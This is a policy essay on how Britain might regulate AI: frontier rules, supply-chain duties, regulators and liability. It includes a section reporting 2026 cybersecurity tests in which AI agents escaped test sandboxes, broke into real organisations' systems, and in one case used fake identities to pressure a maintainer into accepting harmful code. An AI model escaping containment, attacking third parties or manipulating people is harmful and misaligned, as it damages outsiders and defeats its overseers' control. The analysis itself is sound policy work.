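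The evidence on cyberattacks has changed most. ITPro's *The UK government's AI goals are being stifled by 'apocalyptic concerns'* lists cyberattacks among the near-term dangers that the Lords committee put ahead of human extinction. They are now also one of the main reasons for regulating frontier models. Burnham told the Liaison Committee that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. This figure counts reports rather than damage, and organisations may have become better at spotting AI or keener to report it. Burnham also did not say which models the attackers had used. If many used open-weight models, supervising the closed developers would not have stopped them. Even so, the reports make it hard to keep calling the risk speculative.

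The evidence about loss of control is more indirect. Burnham read out part of a letter AISI had sent him the day before, which said that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development. AISI believed that AI's capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", but said it was highly uncertain. On biological weapons, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee cites the head of MI5, Sir Ken McCallum, who has described rogue actors' interest in using AI for this purpose, though that interest does not show that they are able to do so.

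This uncertainty is a strong argument against a ban, which would give up a great deal for little benefit if the danger turned out to be small. It is a weaker argument against duties that would produce evidence about the danger, which is why the Tony Blair Institute could support a bill even though it considered the risks at the time limited.

### The effect on growth

Governments have worried most about economic growth. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that fear of losing investment, especially from American companies, may explain why Labour did not introduce its promised bill in its first parliamentary session. They consider this concern a better argument against frontier regulation than Ng's, but they answer that Britain will gain mainly from using AI, not from developing it. Competition between developers should keep prices down, so most of the value would go to the businesses and people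 who use the models. To gain this value, a country should concentrate on helping them adopt AI, and placing limited duties on a few developers need not hinder adoption.

Some supporters of regulation also argue that rules can encourage adoption by giving the public some reason to trust AI. Public trust in American nuclear power never fully recovered after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, and they think a similar disaster involving AI could be the greatest threat to the industry.

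The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee bases its report on this argument. It cites OECD estimates that AI could raise British productivity growth by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year over the next decade. The committee calculates that the economy could be up to £400 billion larger after ten years. It believes that Britain will not get these benefits unless people trust AI, and that recent incidents have already damaged their trust. It also hopes that British firms could sell AI testing and assurance abroad.

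This is plausible, but the £400 billion is an estimate of what AI might contribute, not of what regulation would add. The committee's summary gives no figure for how many businesses hold back because they distrust frontier models, or how many would change their minds if developers had to report incidents. A haulage company choosing a hiring tool may care much more about the tool's price and whether it works.

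The emphasis on adoption also complicates the case for regulating developers. If most of the economic benefit comes from using frontier models, Britain would lose much of that benefit without access to them. Heavy regulation might lead an American developer to release its models late in Britain or not at all, which would hurt British users. Ritchie and colleagues accept that companies could leave if Britain demanded much more than other countries do, so they want its rules to stay close to the EU's requirements and to commitments developers have already made.

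## The case for duties along the whole supply chain

Some people think it is a mistake to choose between regulating models and regulating their uses. They want Parliament to consider each kind of harm and place the duty on the company best able to prevent it, whether that company trained the model, adapted it or uses the finished tool.

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the American legal economist Guido Calabresi made a similar argument, that the cost of an accident should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented it for the least money. Suppose the model behind the Leeds hiring tool marks down career breaks, and forty firms have built hiring tools on it. The developer could correct the model for £300,000, while the forty firms would have to spend £15,000 each, or £600,000 in total, to work around the fault, so the duty should fall on the developer. If only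 ten firms had used the model for hiring, their workarounds would cost £150,000 in total, and the duty should fall on them.

So the principle doesn't favour either level in advance. It is also hard to apply, because a regulator would rarely know these costs and the number of firms keeps changing. The best precaution often requires several firms to act. The developer might disclose a weakness it has found, the Leeds firm might test its tool for that weakness, and the haulage company might count how many mothers it interviews. Supporters of duties along the chain mostly want this kind of division of labour.

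### Control and the ability to prevent harm

Two of the largest technology companies accept something close to this principle. Ginny Badanes of Microsoft told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February that "responsibility follows meaningful control" (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). She would ask whether a mistake arose in the model, in its deployment, on a platform or through a malicious user. She would hold criminals responsible for using AI to commit fraud, but would still expect companies to fix whatever had made the fraud easy.

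Rob Sherman of Meta thought a court would have to consider who was "in the best position to guard against" the harm, and expected most cases to involve several parties. When Baroness Chakrabarti pressed him on who should answer for a model that gives bad legal advice or manipulates someone, he said he was glad it was not his job to decide. Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK* notes that neither company proposed a specific legal framework.

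Microsoft's wording ties responsibility to control, which is a problem for open-weight models. Sherman told the committee that Meta's approaches included open-sourcing its models, which lets outsiders inspect them. He was not disclaiming responsibility, since he also described Meta's checks before release and the safety tools it gives to deployers. But Meta cannot control the copies after release. Under Microsoft's wording, a developer that irreversibly released a model would bear less responsibility than a competitor that kept its model private, even though the first developer could have prevented harm by testing for longer or not releasing the model. Parliament would be unwise to give developers that reason to surrender control. A duty based on the ability to prevent harm would cover the decision to release.

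The same hearing showed that one company can have several roles. The MP Peter Swallow pointed out that Microsoft's Copilot assistant runs on other companies' models. Badanes replied that Microsoft had more control over its own smaller models but put the others through similar checks when it deployed them. Microsoft would therefore owe a developer's duties for some products and a deployer's for others.

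At an earlier hearing, in October 2025, Baroness Kennedy said experts had told her that AI has too many layers of development for anyone to apportion responsibility. She was unconvinced, and said that the owners of Ford may know nothing about engines but the law can still look for whoever profits. In the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2025), Kevin Fong, a consultant anaesthetist, instead linked responsibility to understanding the technology. He said heart-tracing machines have suggested diagnoses to him since he qualified in 1998, but he is responsible for interpreting the trace because his training taught him the technology's limits. Doctors cannot question some AI systems in the same way, so he was uncertain who should be responsible and thought a new framework was necessary.

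Fong's test fits the prevention principle better than Kennedy's. A company may profit from a tool without being able to make it safer, and it is hard to blame a user for missing a fault that nobody in their position could have seen.

### Why the committee thinks deployers carry too much

The Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in September 2026 that developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to deployers, who are often less powerful, have fewer resources and are not in the best position to identify risks. In its view, the law does not target the companies that create and shape AI systems. The committee's description of deployers fits the haulage company in Cardiff. It fits a large bank or a government department less well, because they can afford specialists and may have enough bargaining power to demand answers from a supplier.

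The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, had made a similar argument three years earlier. In *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023), Matt Davies and Michael Birtwistle found that large parts of the economy, including recruitment, had no regulator able to apply the white paper's principles properly. They wanted the government to clarify the law so that liability was shared proportionately along the chain. They also called for regulators who could deal with developers before harm occurred, reporting duties for foundation model developers, and an ombudsman for people affected by AI.

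Birtwistle's evidence to the committee in October 2025 was, if anything, more critical. He said AI was regulated in Britain "only incidentally and not well", with very few rules on developing, fine-tuning, hosting, selling or buying it outside safety-critical fields such as medicine. He pointed out that any business can now buy a tool to scan CVs, often one built on a large language model.

Birtwistle also criticised the frontier bill that Labour was then planning. Ministers had said it would cover "tomorrow's models, not today's", and he expected it to be too narrow to manage the effects of systems such as ChatGPT. Supporters of duties along the chain disagree mainly on this point with those who would start with frontier developers. A law about catastrophic risks might not help the applicant in Cardiff, even if a company in California caused part of her problem.

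Several regulators disagreed with the committee's diagnosis. Computer Weekly reports that they told the committee the Equality Act already deals with most AI-related discrimination and that they mainly lack money. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the EHRC, compared the effect of its frozen budget to a 35% cut. She wanted the government to fund existing regulators first.

The law on discrimination by employers is reasonably clear, but it is seldom enforced. More money could pay for more enforcement, but it would not give the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) a general power to approve hiring tools before they go on sale.

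### What the committee would require of each company

The committee wants an AI Bill with duties at every stage of a system's life. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*, counts 20 formal recommendations among the 59 numbered findings in the committee's report. Parliament would put broad principles in the Act and leave the detail to codes of practice, which are quicker to update. Low-risk uses such as shopping, planning social events and simple administration would face lighter rules.

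Companies would have to carry out due diligence, which means looking for risks to human rights and taking reasonable steps against them. How much they had to do would depend on their role in the chain and the gravity of the risk. The committee suggests the EU's AI Act as a starting point for defining these duties. That Act treats recruitment as high risk, so if Britain copied its list, the companies behind the Leeds tool might have to do something like this:

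| Company | Possible duties |
|---|---|
| Developer in California | Test the model for bias and tell customers about known weaknesses |
| Software firm in Leeds | Test the finished tool on sample applications and obtain approval before selling it |
| Haulage company in Cardiff | Tell applicants about the tool, monitor who gets interviews and give a manager real power to overrule a score |

The last duty reflects the committee's warning that having a "human in the loop" is not enough to ensure meaningful human involvement. A manager who approves every score without reading the applications would not count.

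Systems that pose a high risk to human rights would need approval before anyone could supply or deploy them. It is unclear how this would work for general-purpose models, since almost any of them could end up in a hiring tool. If that possibility made a model high risk, every general-purpose model would need approval. If it did not, only the Leeds firm would have to apply, and it would have to vouch for a model it could not inspect. The firm would also have to know whether each update from the developer required fresh approval. A workable Act would probably need separate tests for models and finished products, plus a rule on how large a change could be before approval lapsed.

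In the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), Chakrabarti asked why powerful AI systems did not need prior approval as medicines do. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, answered that AI was much more like the internet and that most regulators check compliance after release. His best example of a requirement that applies in advance was the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which sets conditions for automated decisions. Neither comparison quite fits a hiring tool. It does not carry the physical risks of a medicine, but unlike the internet it has one purpose, and a regulator could test it for that purpose before anyone lost a job because of it.

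The committee would ban some uses, such as subliminal techniques, software that infers people's emotions, and "inappropriate" profiling or use of biometric data. A public consultation would settle the list. Rijo reports that the ban would also cover developing or providing very powerful systems that risk widespread and very serious harm, including systems able to evade human control.

This last prohibition is a platform-level rule. It closely resembles Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence and would be just as hard to enforce. Sobel chairs the committee and introduced his bill on 8 September, but Lord Alton chaired the meeting the next day that agreed the report.

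The government had two months to reply, but on 1 December the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) complained that the response, due on 14 November, had still not appeared. The signatories want an AI Bill with mandatory duties across a system's whole life, an independent regulator and no exemptions that weaken people's rights. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* also records that the deadline passed without any commitments.

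The closest thing to an answer is a letter that Narayan (2026) sent to Liam Byrne, the business committee's chair, nine days after the human rights report came out. He made no commitments, writing that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

### A single regulator or a coordinator

The human rights committee wants an independent AI regulator, established by statute, that could set codes of practice, punish companies and take systems off the market. It would also be the central point of contact for anyone with a concern about AI, so the applicant in Cardiff would not have to work out whether her complaint was about data protection, discrimination or employment before making it.

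Lord Holmes's Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill would create an AI Authority with a more modest role. Holmes introduced the bill in November 2023 and the Lords passed it the following May, but it fell when Parliament dissolved for the general election. He reintroduced it in March 2025, and it too failed to become law. The authority would make sure that existing regulators took account of AI and did so consistently. It would look for gaps between their responsibilities, review whether laws on matters such as product safety and privacy suited AI, monitor risks across the economy and accredit independent auditors. MPs requested this search for gaps in 2023, and Narayan had not seen anyone complete it.

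The bill would also give legal force to principles very like those in the white paper and require ministers to make regulations imposing duties on companies:

- Any business that develops, deploys or uses AI would appoint an AI officer responsible for its safe, ethical and unbiased use.
- Anyone training an AI system would give the Authority a record of the third-party data and intellectual property used, and assure it that they had consent.
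- Anyone supplying a product or service that involves AI would give customers clear warnings and labels, and a chance to refuse consent.
- Businesses would let accredited auditors examine their systems.

The second and third duties follow the prevention principle fairly well, because the developer knows what it trained the model on and the supplier deals with the customer. The first duty does not, because it would require both the developer in California and the haulage company to have an AI officer, even though only the developer can retrain the model and the haulage company can barely describe it. The bill says that burdens should be proportionate, so ministers could ask much less of the haulage company, but they would have to work out what to require.

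In his *AI Regulation Report* (2025), Holmes explained why he wanted a general law and described eight people affected by AI. They include a graduate who suspects that shortlisting software is discriminating against her but cannot see how to appeal, a photographer whose work developers have used without payment, and a 14-year-old who trusts a chatbot more than anyone around him. The photographer's problem arises during training and the graduate's when an employer uses a finished product, so neither a law for developers alone nor a law for users alone would cover both.

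The short Lords debate that Holmes opened on 4 June 2026 was about the case for a cross-sector bill in general. According to Hansard, he asked what happens in a field with no competent regulator, and how people could expect consistent treatment when they meet AI in health, education, tax and benefits. The minister, Baroness Lloyd, replied that consistency was not always the most important principle. An energy regulator has to think about decarbonisation, for example, while others concentrate on consumers or competition. The government had written to 19 regulators in January asking how they would enable safe innovation with AI. Her reply was a reasonable defence of specialist regulators, but it did not answer Holmes's question about fields without one.

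Other peers disagreed about how much the sectors have in common. Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd, a former Lord Chief Justice, listed the problems AI raises for lawyers, including confidentiality, bias and copyright, and said other sectors faced exactly the same ones. He wanted one set of principles with adjustments for each sector, and preferably one regulator. Lord Markham thought one regulator could not act across every field. Baroness Antrobus argued that warfare needed its own approach.

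Much of this disagreement disappears if the new body coordinates regulators and fills gaps between them. It could leave medical software to the MHRA and still find a regulator to supervise recruitment. But if it had no power to decide which regulator was responsible, the applicant might have to contact one more office and still find no regulator responsible. Lord Clement-Jones cited an Ada Lovelace Institute finding that 89% of the public support an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers. That is strong support for having a regulator, but it doesn't settle which kind Parliament should create.

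### When several companies share responsibility

Shared duties can leave everyone partly responsible and nobody clearly so. Imagine that the three companies in the hiring chain each run a check that catches 60% of unfair tools, and that their mistakes are unrelated. The chance of an unfair tool getting past all three is:

0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4%

Now suppose that each company, knowing about the other two, switches to a cheaper check that catches only 30%:

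0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 34.3%

If a single company caught 75% because it knew that it alone would be blamed, it would do better, missing 25%. The checks may not be independent either. If the Leeds firm and the haulage company both rely on the developer's published test results, all three companies are relying on the same check.

Supporters can reply that they would give each party different duties, as construction law does. On a British building site, the client, the designers and the contractors each have their own safety duties, and if there is more than one contractor, the client must appoint a principal designer and a principal contractor to coordinate the work. A designer cannot excuse a dangerous design by saying the builder should have noticed it. Parliament could likewise make the developer responsible for giving accurate information about its model, the Leeds firm for testing the complete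 tool, and the haulage company for how it uses the scores.

Some faults would still arise only from the combination of the model, the instructions and the pass mark. Someone has to look at the whole system, and the Leeds firm is the natural choice because it sells the finished tool and can compare results across its customers. It would need a legal right to information from the model's developer and from the employer using the tool, because otherwise the law would make it responsible for things it could not find out.

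In its *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI Written Evidence*, the research programme Responsible AI UK wants "forward-looking responsibility" for preventing harm and "backward-looking accountability" afterwards, with a liability framework for cases that involve several parties. The two need not fall on the same company, so Parliament could divide the work of prevention between three companies and still let an injured person claim from one of them.

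### What it would cost smaller firms

In the Lords debate, Lord Young of Acton warned that red tape would favour established companies that can afford compliance departments over "scrappy upstarts". This objection is a more serious problem for duties along the chain than for a frontier law, which would not apply to the Leeds firm.

If an assessment cost the developer £400,000 and the developer had 40,000 business customers, it could recover the money by charging each of them £10. If the Leeds firm's assessment cost £40,000 but the firm had only 80 customers, it would have to charge each of them £500, fifty times as much.

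The committee answers that the law should not place unjustified burdens on business and that low-risk systems should face fewer requirements. That would spare the Leeds firm if it made low-risk software. It would not help much with the hiring tool, because even three people can build a product that rejects thousands of applicants. Exempting small firms from high-risk duties would leave those applicants unprotected. It would be better to give small firms standard tests, free guidance and access to the developer's results, so that they could meet the same duties at lower cost. Construction law again offers a precedent. A householder who hires a builder is legally a client, but the client's duties normally pass to the contractor.

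Supporters can also argue that small firms already bear costs that larger firms should bear, and that small firms would have less testing to do if the developer had to check for bias and publish its findings.

Any savings for them would depend on the contracts. A developer with a new legal duty could require its customers to do the testing or repay any fine it received, and the Leeds firm would probably have to sign or find another model. If Parliament wants a duty to stay with the company best able to perform it, the Act will have to prevent anyone from contracting out of it.

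## Who oversees a model before anyone outside the company uses it

Most of the duties proposed for the companies behind the hiring tool would begin once somebody had built a product or put it to use. Before that, a developer may spend months training and testing its model, and its staff may already rely on it in their own work. Things can go wrong for outsiders during those months, so regulators cannot safely wait for the first customer. In 2026, several models got into the computer systems of real organisations during tests, with no customer involved.

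### The 2026 testing incidents

All the incidents happened in cybersecurity tests, which measure how well a model can hack. Testers typically give the model a practice network and ask it to find a piece of hidden information. They also switch off the filters that would block such requests from ordinary customers, because the filters would hide what the model can do.

| Developer of the models | Test environment | When it happened | First public account |
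|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI's own | Before 16 July | Hugging Face on 16 July, then OpenAI on 21 July |
| Anthropic | Irregular's | January, and from April | Anthropic on 30 July, with a further incident in September |
| Meta | Irregular's | Before 5 August | Meta on 5 August |
| Google | Irregular's | May | The Wall Street Journal in September |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | AISI's | 25 to 28 July | AISI on 4 August |

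Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, could not tell at first whose agent had broken into its systems. OpenAI (2026) then explained that its models had been taking an internal test when they found a previously unknown flaw in the test environment, reached the internet and searched Hugging Face's servers for the answers. Nobody had told them to attack anyone. OpenAI wrote that its own security team had discovered the unusual activity. But according to *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), by the law firm HSF Kramer, OpenAI said it learned of the problem only after Hugging Face's announcement.

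Anthropic responded by searching the records of 141,006 of its test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, all in test environments run by Irregular, a company that several developers use to test their models' hacking skills. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In one incident, a model reached a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, harmful software that a model had published ran on 15 real systems. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

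In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, which the first search had missed, and revised the company's explanation. Anthropic had originally mostly blamed the test set-up, because the models appeared to believe that everything they found was part of the exercise. It now concluded that the models tended to disregard evidence that the systems were real and were willing to risk harm to finish the task. It found no sign that the models tried to conceal their actions or had goals beyond the exercise. Anthropic also admitted that its checks before release had not revealed a problem this serious.

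The same fault at Irregular affected Meta and Google. Meta's model exploited a weakness in another company's service, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Google's Gemini got into the systems of three companies. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Gemini stopped once it identified the companies as real, and that Irregular had notified all the affected developers in late July. Google contacted the three companies but said nothing publicly for about seven weeks. It had not thought public disclosure necessary, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026).

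The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's own testing body, had an incident too. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of one hacking challenge, with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the person who had to approve it. That person refused. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access without telling them what they must not do with it. Its security staff noticed unusual data leaving the system, and AISI stopped the tests within about an hour. It has found no resulting harm. It briefed the National Cyber Security Centre the same day, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*.

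Nine of the ten runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5. AISI had run the challenge 43 times with that model, so about one run in five went wrong. In Anthropic's first search, only six runs out of 141,006 had led to an intrusion, or about one in 23,500. The two rates are not directly comparable because AISI counted failed attempts, all of its agents had internet access, and some reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind. But at Anthropic's rate, an outside tester who watched 500 runs would have only about a 2% chance of seeing this kind of behaviour.

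None of these incidents was a disaster, but they show that a model can harm people outside the company before anyone has turned it into a product, and that the victims may never find out unless the developer investigates.

### Which British law would have applied

Suppose one of these agents had got into the haulage company's computers in Cardiff and copied its job applications. The company would normally have to notify the ICO, if feasible within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, and the ICO could examine whether the company's security had been good enough. HSF Kramer explain that this duty is the same whether the attacker is a person or an AI agent. However, the duty falls on the victim, and the 72 hours start only when the victim notices the breach.

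Britain has no rule requiring a developer to report an intrusion carried out by its model. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European AI Office without undue delay, although whether an intrusion counts as serious depends on its consequences.

The other sector regulators would have had little to examine, because no patient, borrower or social media user was using the model. The FCA could question a bank about its defences if an agent broke into the bank's systems, but it does not supervise an AI developer's tests.

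That leaves the criminal law. Section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to cause a computer to do something with intent to gain access to a program or data, if the access is unauthorised and the person knows it. An AI agent is not a legal person, so a prosecutor would have to prove that the people who ran the test had this intent and knowledge.

An intrusion that nobody intended very probably falls outside section 1 of the Act. People who run a hacking test do intend the model to break into a computer, and under the Act that intent need not be directed at any particular computer. But the access they intend is to a practice machine whose owner has agreed to it. By OpenAI's account, its staff neither intended nor foresaw that their models would enter Hugging Face's systems.

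Two other offences require only recklessness about damage, but the defendant must still have known that the act was unauthorised. Section 3 covers unauthorised acts that may impair a computer, and section 3ZA covers those that cause or risk serious damage to, for example, human welfare or the economy. In both sections, doing an act includes causing somebody or something else to do it, which could describe setting an agent to work. HSF Kramer doubt that section 3 would apply to someone who did not know that the agent was attacking another company's computer, and describe the question of an operator's knowledge and intent as untested.

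Another law firm, Mishcon de Reya, points out in *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) that after so much publicity, the next developer will find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen an intrusion. This would help a victim who sued for negligence more than it would help a prosecutor, because foreseeing that an agent might attack somebody is different from knowing that it is doing so without permission. A developer that discovered an intrusion and let it continue would face much greater legal risk. The firm sees a possible gap in the Act and asks whether it should be an offence to negligently or recklessly release a system that can cause real harm to other people's computers.

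### Models with no deployer

One of the models that attacked Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release and has since deactivated. A law requiring developers to have their models tested before release would never have applied to it.

Developers do more with their unreleased models than test them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company's internal use of autonomous agents had outgrown traditional ways of monitoring access. By the end of August, Anthropic had extended its monitoring to most of this use, though such monitoring reviews agents' actions after they happen. It was also building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

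Regulating uses covers some of what a developer does with an unreleased model, because the developer is then its own deployer and existing law already applies to it. If it used the model to shortlist applicants for its London office, the Equality Act would apply as it does to the haulage company. But developers mainly use these models for software and AI research, and Britain has no sector regulator for either. AI research is also the use that AISI warned Burnham about in November. Nobody outside the company can try an unreleased model, so customers cannot complain about it and independent researchers cannot find its faults.

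When a developer releases a model's weights openly, thousands of people and firms may deploy it, and the developer has no reliable way to find out who they are. The FCA can still supervise a bank that downloads the model, but if a fraudster downloads it, no host can cut off access.

The safeguards that developers rely on for closed models do not help much once a model can be downloaded. Anthropic believe the safeguards on their generally available models would have blocked what happened in the tests. These include filters that check each request and answer as it passes through the service, but a person running a downloaded model can leave them out. The last opportunity to prevent misuse is therefore before release, when there is no deployer to regulate.

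A developer could reduce the risk by first offering a model through its own service for some months, watching how people misuse it, and publishing the parameters only if the results were reassuring. No British law requires this. In the United States, Reuters reports, the Trump administration has told developers that the planned voluntary tests will not cover open-weight models.

Open release also has benefits, as the Hugging Face incident showed. When the company's staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, their requests were blocked by safeguards that had no way to separate people investigating an attack from people planning one. The staff instead used an open-weight model on their own servers, which also kept the stolen passwords in the evidence inside the company. HSF Kramer add that restricting closed models achieves little if an equally capable open one is available.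 That is a good reason to check open-weight models before release at least as carefully as closed ones, though a check in one country would not stop a developer in another.

### How much AISI can see

By agreement, developers let researchers at the AI Security Institute (AISI) use new models before release, sometimes without the filters, and the tests have produced useful information. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model, announced by Anthropic in April, was a step up from earlier frontier models and significantly better at simulated attacks that require many steps. OpenAI cited AISI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol as evidence that models can increasingly sustain long and complicated attacks. In their commentary *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities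 through tests before release. Other countries' safety institutes also use AISI's testing software.

People who want to leave AISI as it is think developers are open with it because it is not a regulator and cannot punish them. AISI may also be more candid about itself than an enforcement body would be. It published an account of its own incident within about a week and admitted it had been too slow to reconsider whether agents should have open access to the internet.

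The developers' response supports this view to some extent. Anthropic and OpenAI both brought in METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic agreed to let METR see records from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. A British inspector with statutory powers might not have learned more, or learned it sooner. But both companies had chosen to be open, while Google learned of the same fault at the same contractor in the same month and chose not to publish.

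AISI has no power to make developers give it access to their models or act on its findings. Before the 2024 election, MPs found that its access was incomplete. Access later improved, but in September 2026 the White House asked frontier developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their reviews, according to reports cited by Cavanaugh and Camilleri. Access resumed after 17 days. A model released during that time could have reached the British public before AISI had seen it.

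Developers can also interrupt testing for good reasons. Anthropic paused all outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models after the summer's incidents. When it resumed them, it asked testers to commit to four practices: normally keeping the test environment off the internet, checking before each test that the environment is properly sealed, telling the model exactly what it may attack, and monitoring it throughout. These precautions are sensible, and AISI has decided on similar ones, but Anthropic was still setting the terms for outside tests of its own models.

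The voluntary arrangement is also limited by AISI's focus on models approaching release. A developer can keep all its promises and never have reason to show AISI a prototype for internal use. AISI can download open-weight models without anyone's permission, but only once they are publicly available.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI can no longer take its access for granted. They would prefer AISI to put more effort into work that depends less on early access, such as helping British testing firms grow and researching ways to verify what AI agents have done. They do not recommend legal powers. Their caution about access is justified, but a British power to inspect models might not have prevented the interruption in September, which the developers' own government requested. Such a power would be more useful against a company that was merely reluctant to give access.

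### How far each position covers this period

Supporters of waiting can cite how quickly the companies reacted. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on the day it found signs of a problem. Within six weeks it had moved its riskier tests to more secure machines and installed a monitor that blocks a model's attempts to leave the test environment. Parliament could not have passed a law in that time. But waiting lets each company decide what the public learns. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) notes that Google has not identified the Gemini model involved.

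Regulating uses covers very little of this period unless hacking tests count as a use, which they could. British laboratories that handle dangerous microbes must follow legal containment rules whatever their research is for, and Parliament could make similar rules for testing AI agents without regulating general-purpose models as such. These rules would apply to Irregular and AISI, neither of which is a developer. They would not cover other kinds of internal deployment or an open-weight release.

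Opponents of an AI Act can also argue that criminal and security law could be used instead. Parliament could amend the Computer Misuse Act to cover people who recklessly let an AI agent loose on other people's systems. It could also extend cybersecurity reporting duties to AI developers. HSF Kramer already expects the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to widen such duties for other organisations. Victims could sue as well. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *AI liability enters the real world* summarises an analysis by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group that clarifies how English law applies to new technology. The Taskforce expects courts to ask the usual questions about foreseeability and reasonable care. The law firm says that liability can still arise when a system acts autonomously.

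This is a reasonable way to deal with intrusions, and it would not require a legal definition of a frontier model. But a criminal offence could discourage developers from looking for evidence against themselves. Anthropic found its fourth incident only because it went back over its records, and it eventually searched about 481 million of them. A company that feared prosecution might stop much sooner, unless the law protected those who reported promptly. Criminal law also applies mainly after an offence has been committed. It would not entitle anyone to examine an unreleased model, and it could not recover an open-weight one.

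Regulation of developers could cover the whole period, but only if the duties fall on the company and include its tests and internal use. A law that only required more testing before release could make matters worse, because tests of this kind caused the incidents. The law would also have to regulate how developers and their contractors carry out the tests.

The incidents also involved a type of company that proposals for shared duties along the supply chain tend to overlook. One mistake in Irregular's test environment affected three developers, although Irregular did not train the models, host them for customers or build products with them. According to Sabin, a person familiar with the matter told Axios that Irregular and the developers had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Anthropic also blamed a misunderstanding. Supporters of duties along the chain could reasonably argue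 that the law should prevent such confusion by requiring a developer to settle who will check the internet connection before it lends anyone a model with the safeguards off.

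## Who is answerable when a model fails inside another company's product

General-purpose models mostly reach people through products that carry another company's name. If a model fails, the people harmed usually know which company to complain to, but that company may be unable to fix the fault or even explain it.

In an invented example, a British bank answers customers' questions through an assistant in its app. A software firm in Bristol built the assistant on a model from a developer in California. In March the developer updates the model. The developer's tests show that the new version is slightly worse at noticing exceptions in long documents, but the developer does not tell the firms that use the model. Over the next two months the assistant wrongly tells 6,000 people that they can repay their mortgages early without a charge. They repay, and the charges average £1,500 each, or £9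 million in total. The new version also gives less complete answers to people who write imperfect English. As a result, 2,000 customers in financial difficulty, most of them born abroad, never hear about payment holidays and pay £500 each in avoidable fees, or £1 million in total.

Any of the three companies could have prevented this. The bank could have checked a sample of answers against its mortgage terms, and the Bristol firm could have repeated its own tests before switching to the new version. The developer could have done so most easily, because it already knew about the weakness and only had to disclose it.

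### What the bank owes its customers

The customers would probably get their money back without going to court. Under the FCA's Consumer Duty, a bank must avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers, and it remains responsible for work it gives to a supplier. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free for customers, can order compensation without finding out why the model failed. The FCA could also make the bank repay all 8,000 people, including those who never complained. The FCA could not order the Bristol firm or the developer to pay anything, because it authorises neither, and designating the developer as a critical third party would not change that.

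So the bank pays £10 million. This is partly fair, because the bank chose the assistant, put its name on it and could have checked the answers.

Data protection law also places most responsibility on the bank, which is the controller of its customers' data. The Bristol firm is a processor if it only follows the bank's instructions, and the developer may be neither controller nor processor if it never sees the conversations. Customers can claim compensation from a controller involved in unlawful processing, but from a processor only if it broke its own legal duties or departed from its instructions. These roles depend on who makes decisions about the data, which doesn't reliably show who could have fixed the model.

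Many of the customers might have no data protection claim, because a false statement about mortgages in general is not personal data, though one about what a particular customer owes probably is. Claims are also hard to combine. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), the Supreme Court refused to let one man claim on behalf of about four million iPhone users without proving what each had suffered.

The customers who missed out on payment holidays could bring a claim under the Equality Act. Poorer service for people who write imperfect English puts some ethnic and national groups at a particular disadvantage, which is indirect discrimination unless the bank can justify it. The bank is liable even if it did not intend to discriminate. The Bristol firm would generally be liable only if it acted as the bank's agent or knowingly helped it to discriminate, and the developer is even less directly involved.

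These customers are unlikely to sue, because none of them can see that people with better English got better answers. Ellen Lefley, of the legal charity JUSTICE, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in December 2025 that the right to information about automated decisions does not cover decisions a person makes with help from AI. The bank could find the pattern by comparing answers across its customers, and the developer could find it by testing the model with different styles of English.

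### What the bank can recover from its suppliers

Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, a self-driving car's insurer compensates the injured person and can then claim from whoever was responsible. The bank is in a similar position, but what it can recover depends mainly on its contract.

Suppose the Bristol firm has capped its liability to the bank at £1.2 million, and the developer has capped its liability to the Bristol firm at £200,000. If both claims succeed up to those caps, the bank bears £8.8 million of the £10 million loss and the Bristol firm bears £1 million. The developer, which had the cheapest precaution available, bears £200,000, or 2%.

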